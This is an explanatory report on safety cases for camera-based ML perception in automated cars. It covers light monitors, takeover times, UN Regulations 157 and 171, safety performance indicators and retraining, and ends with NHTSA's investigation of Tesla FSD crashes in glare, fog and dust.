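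The light monitor in Example 43 can't detect sudden glare. If a separate glare monitor requested a takeover, the driver would look up into the same low sun, and the glare might be gone a few seconds later. Slowing down until the glare passes seems a better response.

A driver who isn't watching has to notice the takeover request, look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to consider the human's role when they set requirements for the ML component, including automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system too much. A team that relies on the driver to take over at dusk should therefore plan for the driver to be distracted.

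A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over, and sunset affects every vehicle in a city at about the same time. If 500 driverless taxis all stop when daylight fades to the same level, they could block streets across the city during the winter rush hour. Their operator knows when the sun sets, so it could bring them back to the depot beforehand.

### How long drivers need

Researchers have measured takeover times mainly in driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) when nothing dangerous was happening. They typically needed about four and a half seconds if they had nothing else to do, and about six if they were reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds.

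*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but their driving was generally worse. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to when the driver starts to steer or brake, which may happen before the driver understands the situation. People in a simulator know that researchers are observing them, so a tired driver on a real motorway could well be slower.

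### Other responses and what they require

Besides a handover, Hawkins and colleagues' claim G6.9 allows redundancy (a second way of doing the same job) or a safe mode with reduced functions. The main options for poor light are below.

| Response | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | A forecast of the light for the whole trip | Sudden glare, or a tunnel missing from the map |
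| Slow down | A classifier that still finds people at a shorter, known distance | A pedestrian it would miss at any distance |
| Rely on another sensor | Evidence that this sensor is good enough in the dark, and software that acts on it alone | A problem that affects both sensors |
| Request a takeover | A driver who is ready and can see | Low sun, a sleeping driver or an empty car |
| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | A reasonably safe place to stop, and enough perception to reach it | A narrow tunnel, or the fast lane of a motorway |

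Refusing to start is the safest of these because the car is still parked. But a car that checks the light only at the start will start a 40-minute trip even if it will be too dark in 30 minutes.

Relying on another sensor can reduce the demands on the classifier, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the classifier's safety requirements to reflect this. The team then needs evidence that the car is safe when it drives without the classifier. For example, if radar detects pedestrians only at short range, the car may have to stay below 30 km/h.

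The minimal risk manoeuvre is usually the last resort, but it can depend on the same cameras as normal driving. A car that changes lanes to reach the hard shoulder has to check for traffic behind it, and darkness may affect that check too.

### Six hundred metres at motorway speed

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, must escalate within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car is then meant to brake at no more than 4 m/s² until it stops.

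At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the braking distance is

v² / (2a) = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The table adds the two-second detection delay of the light monitor described earlier and assumes that the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre.

| Time | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The light falls below the limit | 0 m |
| 2 s | The monitor raises an alarm and the car requests a takeover | 72 m |
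| 6 s | Latest time for a more insistent request | 217 m |
| 12 s | Earliest start of the minimal risk manoeuvre | 433 m |
| 21 s | The car stops | 596 m |

A driver who responds to the request after six seconds takes over at 289 metres. The car would have stopped before the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over.

Regulation No. 157 requires the system to keep operating until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre begins. This is generally sensible, because switching off suddenly would be worse. But in poor light, the car continues to rely on the classifier for at least ten seconds after detecting that the light is too poor for it. At this speed, the regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres, and the car travels nearly three times that distance before the manoeuvre starts.

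On a clear evening, the margin between the monitor's threshold and the recorded limit gives the car enough time to stop. If the light changes suddenly, the car has to slow down immediately, which the regulation allows during a takeover request. Suppose poor light halves the detection range from 150 to 75 metres, which is enough for 90 km/h according to the regulation's table. If the car brakes to 90 km/h as soon as the monitor raises the alarm, it stops after about 415 metres instead of 596.

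For events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching them. If the team treats a tunnel on the map as such an event, a car travelling at 130 km/h must issue the request about 525 metres before the entrance. Stopping in front of a tunnel is also hazardous, so testing the detector in tunnels may be the better solution.

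The car must also check that the driver is available. It requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. A driver who has just fallen asleep could therefore count as available for up to 30 seconds. The car's screens must stop showing films when the request begins, but a film on the driver's phone will keep playing.

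### When the driver should already be watching

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to Level 2 systems. Manufacturers declare the boundaries within which the system is designed to assist, and the regulation lists light conditions as one possible boundary. If the system detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must warn the driver in good time. If it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. There is no ten-second wait because the driver should already be watching.

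A driver can look away for five seconds before the car has to warn them. The car must intensify the warning within another three seconds and begin a safe stop within ten more. The driver can therefore look away for up to 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

Regulation No. 171 also allows for systems that may not be able to detect all their boundaries. In that case, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that the system is still safe. The manufacturer might argue, for example, that drivers notice glare as soon as it affects the camera. This argument is weak when the sun is low, because the glare dazzles the driver as well.

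Both regulations may have changed recently, as the Council of the European Union listed modifications to them for a possible vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, one proposal for Regulation No. 171 would let systems omit the request to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the light fails may need longer to take control.

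The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules being drawn up alongside it also cover automated vehicles that still need a person as a fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, such a vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if that person doesn't respond. This term is more modest than "minimal risk" and better suits a car that has stopped in an unlit lane, where it could still be hit.

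### When violations show that the record is wrong

The assumption that the car is driving in daylight fails every evening. If the car detects this in time and the driver takes over, the safety case needs no change because it already accounts for these events. Violations affect the safety case when they happen more often than expected or when the response doesn't work.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87. This is acceptable because the vehicle is expected to meet the object only once every ten hours, so the classifier makes an error every 77 hours on average. If the vehicle meets the object three times as often, the classifier makes an error every 26 hours, although it hasn't changed. Picardi and colleagues suggest a monitor that counts the classifier's predictions and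 triggers a review if their frequency shifts.

Counting violations from the classifier's own output works badly if darkness causes the shift. A classifier that misses pedestrians at night reports fewer of them, so the road seems to have become emptier. It is better to count violations with an independent measurement, such as a light sensor.

The team also needs to decide how many violations suggest that an assumption is wrong. Suppose the safety case assumes that the car encounters sudden darkness once every ten hours on average. The team would then expect ten cases in 100 hours. If cases occur independently at that rate, the probability of 19 or more is less than 1%, so a count of 19 strongly suggests that the assumption is wrong. A count of 12 could easily be chance. If most of the cases come from one tunnel on a driver's regular commute, they aren't independent, and the team should add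 the tunnel to the map.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to test the safety case. Each SPI links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence contradicts the claim, even if there hasn't been an accident. An ordinary performance figure, such as the average distance between takeovers, needn't be linked to any claim.

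The SPIs below are invented examples for the daylight assumption.

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | What a breach suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects poor light within two seconds | Late or missing alarms | 1 in 10,000 hours | The monitor is too slow or misses violations |
| Drivers take over when the car asks | Requests that end in a minimal risk manoeuvre | 1 in 200 | The handover doesn't suit real drivers |
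| The classifier finds at least 93% of pedestrians above 2,000 lux | Pedestrians missed above that limit, according to lidar | 7% | The limit is too low, or another condition matters |

The last SPI is especially useful because, like an audit of the monitors' alarms, it can reveal an assumption nobody recorded.

Picardi and colleagues also recommend leading indicators, events that tend to come before accidents. Their examples are emergency stops and disengagements (when the car returns control to the driver). If either becomes more frequent, the team should look for the cause.

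Manufacturers already have to collect some of this information. Under Regulation No. 171, they must report at least once a year how often the system switched itself off because it had exceeded a boundary. The required figure doesn't separate darkness from other boundaries, and it leaves out violations the system failed to detect, so a low number could result from either few violations or a poor monitor. Regulation No. 157 requires cars to record the time of each takeover request and the general reason for it, but not the light level. A team that wants to use SPIs for light has to record the light level separately.

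The new rules for automated driving make such data more important. In March 2026, GlobalAutoRegs reported that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) confirms that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report performance after deployment.

### Updating the safety case after retraining

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, a method for keeping a safety case current by linking its claims and assumptions to data from operation. Engineers identify what could weaken the argument, monitor for it, analyse the results and respond by changing the system or the safety case. Picardi and colleagues note that this work doesn't explain how to apply the method to ML components.

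Retraining is the main difficulty. Even a small change to the training data can affect a model in ways nobody can predict, so current practice would require the team to repeat the whole AMLAS process. Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance", which would keep the parts of the safety case that a change doesn't affect:

1. The team writes the safety case and uses its assumptions, context, evidence and justifications to decide what to monitor. It also records the reason for each monitor.
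2. When a monitor triggers a review, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may restrict the vehicle's operation, retrain the model or do both.
3. If the team retrains the model, it repeats only the affected AMLAS activities, then updates the safety case and the monitors.

The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. This saves data and training time, but it doesn't by itself keep earlier test results valid. Every output passes through the retrained layers, so a classifier may now miss pedestrians in daylight that it used to find. The team has to rerun its daylight tests, but it can reuse the images, their labels and the evidence that the labels are correct, which may have been the most expensive part of the work.

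Picardi and colleagues present transfer assurance as a concept and haven't tested it experimentally. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models trained in stages.

### A new camera, a northern city and night driving

The daylight assumption shows how much work different changes can cause. Suppose a car driving in Madrid has a recorded limit of 2,000 lux.

**A new camera.** The manufacturer replaces the camera with one whose pixels collect half as much light. If the random arrival of photons is the only source of noise, the new camera needs twice as much light for the same signal-to-noise ratio, so a first estimate of the new limit is 4,000 lux. To find the actual limit, the team has to test the classifier with images from the new camera, even if it doesn't retrain the model. It also has to recalibrate any monitor that uses the camera's exposure and gain.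 The vehicle's hazards and the drivers' takeover times stay the same. Under both UN regulations, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any modification to the approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether to require new tests.

**A move to Helsinki.** The camera, model and limit in lux stay the same, but the sun behaves differently. Around the equinoxes, it sinks after sunset at about

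15° × cos(latitude) per hour

After sunset, the sun takes about 31 minutes to sink six degrees below the horizon in Madrid and 48 minutes in Helsinki. The slower dusk gives drivers more time to take over. But in midwinter the noon sun reaches only about 6° above the horizon in Helsinki, compared with 26° in Madrid. Glare is possible throughout a clear day, and heavy cloud may keep the light below the limit even at noon. The team has to revise the description of the operating environment and the exposure ratings in the hazard analysis, and add tests with low sun and snow. Tests in ordinary bright light remain useful if the streets and pedestrians are similar enough.

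The manufacturer now wants to remove the daylight assumption so that the car can drive at night. The team needs a robustness requirement for darkness, night images for training and testing, and a new analysis of hazards such as oncoming headlights. If it retrains the model, it also has to repeat the daylight tests. The team also needs a monitor for the car's own headlights, because the assurance now depends on them.

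| Evidence | New camera | Move to Helsinki | Night driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Check | Revise | Extend |
| ML safety requirements | Keep | Check for low sun and snow | Extend to darkness |
| Existing labelled images | Keep if the old images resemble the new ones | Keep and add local ones | Keep and add night ones |
| Classifier tests | Repeat | Add new conditions | Repeat and extend |
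| Light monitor | Recalibrate | Check in local conditions | Redesign |
| Takeover trials | Keep | Repeat if winter conditions differ | Repeat at night |

The move to Helsinki is the easiest change to underestimate because no engineer has changed a part or a line of code, so nothing in the development process prompts a review. The record or an SPI has to prompt it instead.

### Restricting the car or improving the classifier

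If violations are too frequent, the manufacturer can restrict the car's operation or improve the classifier. Picardi and colleagues list both options and say there is no guidance yet on how to choose.

The manufacturer can introduce a restriction as soon as it discovers a problem and remove it later. A restriction does not change the classifier, so the existing test results remain valid. It is also the only safe choice if the camera can't capture enough detail in the dark.

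But a restriction creates more handovers. If 1,000 cars each hand over control on 250 evenings a year, there are 250,000 handovers. If one in 1,000 of those ends with a car stopped in a traffic lane, that happens 250 times a year. People also have to drive in the dark themselves, and the manufacturer shouldn't assume that they do it more safely than the system would. In Helsinki, the system might be unavailable for most of a winter day, and frustrated owners may look for ways around the restriction.

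Improving the classifier can remove these handovers and make the system more useful, but it takes longer and requires new evidence. Until that evidence is complete, the manufacturer has no basis for letting the car use the new classifier at night.

In most cases, the manufacturer should therefore restrict the car first and improve the classifier while the restriction is in place. Hawkins and colleagues mention shadow deployment, in which a new system runs in its real environment while a stable system remains in use. The new classifier could process night images while a person drives, without affecting the brakes. Engineers could then compare its output with lidar data and the driver's actions. This would show how often the classifier misses pedestrians on real roads at night, but not how the car would behave if it acted on the output. The team still needs to test that on a closed track in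 the dark.

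## Tesla's detection of reduced visibility under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to observe the road. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, began investigating crashes in which glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. The investigation now centres on whether FSD detects such conditions and warns the driver in time. In *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Ott (2026) classes FSD as Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must pay full attention despite the product's name.

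### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone. It also developed software to detect degraded vision and sent it to new and existing cars as an update. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who wrote that the radar was turned off because vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). That could be true on average but false in a dust cloud, where radar may supply the only useful reading. Thick dust is rare, so an average over all driving would barely reflect radar's value there.

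Without radar, the car also depends more on visibility. The assumption of a clear view used to apply to only one of its two sensors, but FSD now needs a clear view to detect anything ahead.

Tesla has given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. The document doesn't appear to be public, and its title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla knew, because it could refer to a test result or to an argument that Tesla later rejected.

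### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering areas of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the others as Model 3s.

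The agency closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had listed nine crashes, and the totals were still one death and one injury. None of the nine crashes was identified through a consumer complaint. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives information from Tesla as the source for two. The other seven have report numbers under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance.

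In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla updated its degradation detection system after the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. The company reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing the update the next day. Tesla later concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning might have affected a crash without preventing it, so three is an upper estimate of the crashes the update would have prevented.

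NHTSA's opening summary of the engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the agency's concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that point NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. The website Drive Tesla Canada reproduces this summary, which has the same title as the closing one.

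All nine cases are crashes, so they exclude every drive on which the software warned the driver in time, as well as every false alarm. Three out of nine is therefore not the update's detection rate. To calculate a missed-violation rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD cars encountered reduced visibility.

NHTSA has also narrowed the alleged problem. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it described a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A car that performs badly in fog but warns its driver early could have the first problem without the second.

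### Assumption, monitor or response

NHTSA hasn't said publicly which assumption failed, but the crashes suggest it may have been that the cameras can see far enough ahead for FSD to find a vehicle or pedestrian in time. Recording this assumption as "good light" would be wrong, because low sun or bright fog can keep the cameras from seeing far enough even when there is plenty of light.

The degradation detection system monitors this assumption at runtime and relies mainly on the driver to respond. The agency's statement that the system did not detect the conditions "and/or" alert the driver in time covers several different failures.

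| What happened in the car | What failed | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The software never detected the glare | The monitor missed a violation | No degradation signal in the car's logs |
| It detected the glare too late | The monitor was too slow | The time from the obscured view to detection |
| It detected the glare in time but didn't tell the driver | The alert failed | The time from detection to the alert |
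| It alerted the driver in time, but the driver didn't act | The handover failed | The time from the alert to the crash, and a record of the driver's behaviour |

NHTSA's public summaries don't assign each crash to one of these rows, but the information it has since requested could make that possible. For every crash, NHTSA asks for the number and type of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the crash. One type is "non-driver facing", which would cover a signal the software recorded but never showed to the driver.

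A timely alert can also fail because the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver watching the road can hear a chime but may overlook a yellow message on a screen. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent alerts less annoying, but that is a guess. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

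Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring won't activate if the driver wears sunglasses. Drivers often put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so low sun could lead to the loss of the attention check while also degrading the road cameras and dazzling the driver. NHTSA has not reported that this happened in any of the nine crashes.

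### The questions a record would have to answer

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Request 7 covers much of what a record of key assumptions should contain. For each approach FSD has used to detect objects and events since 2020, NHTSA asks which reduced-visibility conditions:

- may diminish the system's ability to detect and plan a path forward;
- it recognises while staying engaged;
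- it recognises before disengaging and handing control to the driver;
- it cannot recognise.

The most dangerous conditions are those that degrade the system but that its monitor doesn't detect, because the system performs worse without the monitor warning the driver. Tesla can't find these conditions by studying the monitor's alarms, since they trigger none. It needs an independent source, such as crash investigations or a comparison with radar.

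Reduced visibility can be dangerous even when FSD detects it. If FSD detects fog and stays engaged, Tesla needs evidence that the system works well enough in fog of that density. NHTSA therefore asks how severe the condition must be before the system's decision changes, and which measurements determine this.

The agency also wants the timing of each step:

1. From the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises reduced visibility.
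2. From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage.
3. From initial detection until the system alerts the driver.
4. From the alert until the system disengages.

The first and third intervals determine how much warning the driver gets. In an invented example, dust obscures the view of a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 113 km/h, or 31.3 metres a second. The software takes three seconds to recognise the dust and another second to alert the driver. By then the car has travelled 125 metres and has 75 left, but it needs about 82 to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Even a driver who braked at the instant of the alert would hit the vehicle at about 30 km/h. If recognition took one second instead of three, the driver could take 1.5 seconds to react and still stop with about 9 metres to spare. Reporting the response time without the detection time can therefore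 make a system look much safer than it is.

Other requests match fields in the model entry for the lighting assumption.

| Field in the record | Information NHTSA requests |
|---|---|
| Limit | Measurements such as visibility range or fog density |
| Evidence | Maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Monitor | Its logic, thresholds, correct detections, misses and false alarms |
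| Response | The driver alerts, and any braking or steering when the system disengages |
| Occasion for review | Each relevant software change, its reason and its effect on safety |

If Tesla has no performance figures or comparable tests for a condition, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from performance in clear, well-lit conditions and explain the basis for that expectation. This would reveal assumptions that Tesla has no test results for. But the list of conditions leaves out airborne dust, one of the hazards that led to the investigation.

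In Request 15, NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of examples with fog, with glare and with dust. This suggests that Tesla trained the monitors on data, so they have key assumptions of their own. The breakdown by condition could show, for example, that the test set contains too few dust scenes to support any claim about dust.

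Request 16 covers changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility. Tesla must report whether these changes made the software miss more real cases, which could make a warning less likely when drivers need one.

### Darkness that headlights can clear

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. In a footnote, the agency explains that headlights may clear darkness and windscreen wipers may clear general rain. Exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

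An ordinary night is therefore outside this definition if the headlights provide enough light, even though it violates the daylight-only classifier's assumption. A team that copied the definition into its own record could fail to check whether it had tested its classifier by headlight. The definition is less clear about a pedestrian standing beyond the reach of the headlights, because the vehicle can't clear that darkness, but the definition's examples are obscurants and light sources.

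The definition also depends on how well the system performs. Bright sunlight counts as reduced visibility if it stops FSD from classifying objects properly, but not if the camera compensates for it. Defining a condition by its effect is reasonable for a crash investigation, but it would be almost circular as a rule for a runtime monitor, which would have to detect that the classifier was failing in order to recognise the condition. An assumption therefore needs a limit that engineers can check before they know whether the classifier is right, such as a visibility distance or a sun angle.

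### Crashes that may be missing from the count

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under investigation. The agency's summaries don't describe the limitations in detail.

To count a relevant crash, Tesla has to identify the event as a crash, establish that FSD was engaged and recognise that visibility was poor, and it can miss the crash at any of these steps. If, hypothetically, each step independently found 80% of the relevant cases, the final count would include only 0.8³, or about 51%, of them.

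The last step is especially difficult for this investigation. If engineers search the logs for a degradation signal, they will miss the crashes of most interest, in which the monitor failed to produce one. They would also have to examine video or weather records. The July request partly addresses this by including conditions that someone identified after the crash or that a consumer alleged, even if the car did not detect them. It also counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a late disengagement doesn't remove the crash from the total.

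Late reporting is a separate problem because it only delays a crash's entry into the count, whereas a crash that nobody identifies is never counted. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA announced an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes occurred. The report of the fatal crash in the visibility investigation took almost seven months to reach NHTSA.

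### Tesla's position

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to Ott's article about a different FSD investigation. This is consistent with a Level 2 system. An attentive driver can see fog and slow down without waiting for an alert.

The driver can't see whether the software has lost track of the car ahead, so a display or an alert has to provide that information. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may have been unaware that the conditions were inhibiting FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. The monitor is therefore still needed when a driver is supervising, although NHTSA has not published enough about the drivers' behaviour to show how much an earlier alert would have helped.

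NHTSA also questions whether Tesla's public statements match its instructions to drivers. It lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". The company's website uses the slogan "Drives for You", with a footnote saying that the driver must actively supervise the car. A driver who believes the posts has less reason to expect that poor visibility will limit FSD.

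Tesla's technical response to glare is "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA's paraphrase of an April 2025 earnings call, the company described this as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation of its cameras in glare. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, which could help. For example, if a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and ordinary processing reduces them evenly to 256, two bright areas that differ by ten levels in the raw data may have the same value in the processed image.

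Raw readings, however, can't restore detail in a saturated pixel or undo the scattering of sunlight on a dirty windscreen. "Eliminates" is therefore a very strong claim, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind it. Even if Tesla is right about glare, fog and dust would still reduce visibility because they block light before it reaches the camera.

The agency also wants to know which cars and FSD versions have the capability, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. If photon counting works as Tesla claims, glare that the camera can now handle may no longer meet the July definition of reduced visibility. Older cars would still need a monitor for that glare if they can't use the new software.

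### The investigation in late 2026

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August the company asked for more time on eight requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the driver alerts. The next day NHTSA extended the deadline for these eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answer to Request 7, which includes a question about conditions the system cannot recognise, was still due on 12 August.

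Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. Much of the detail may stay confidential, because Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covered marked parts of the company's first response. On 20 October 2026, Digital Trends still described EA26002 as an engineering analysis and listed no resulting recall in its timeline. No finding, recall or closure is known as of December 2026. An engineering analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics, but it is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

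In November 2026, Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reported that Tesla had begun distributing FSD version 15, which updates every part of its end-to-end driving network. Tesla claims that the new version adapts better to bad weather and improves the rate of safety-critical events requiring driver intervention 25-fold, but has not explained how it calculated that figure. The update also extends the cabin camera's attention check to more situations with sunglasses and adds a quiet mode that reduces visual and audible notifications. Sözcü doesn't specify whether quiet mode affects visibility alerts. Test results from an earlier version can't establish how well the new network performs in glare, fog or dust, or whether the existing monitor still detects the network's failures.
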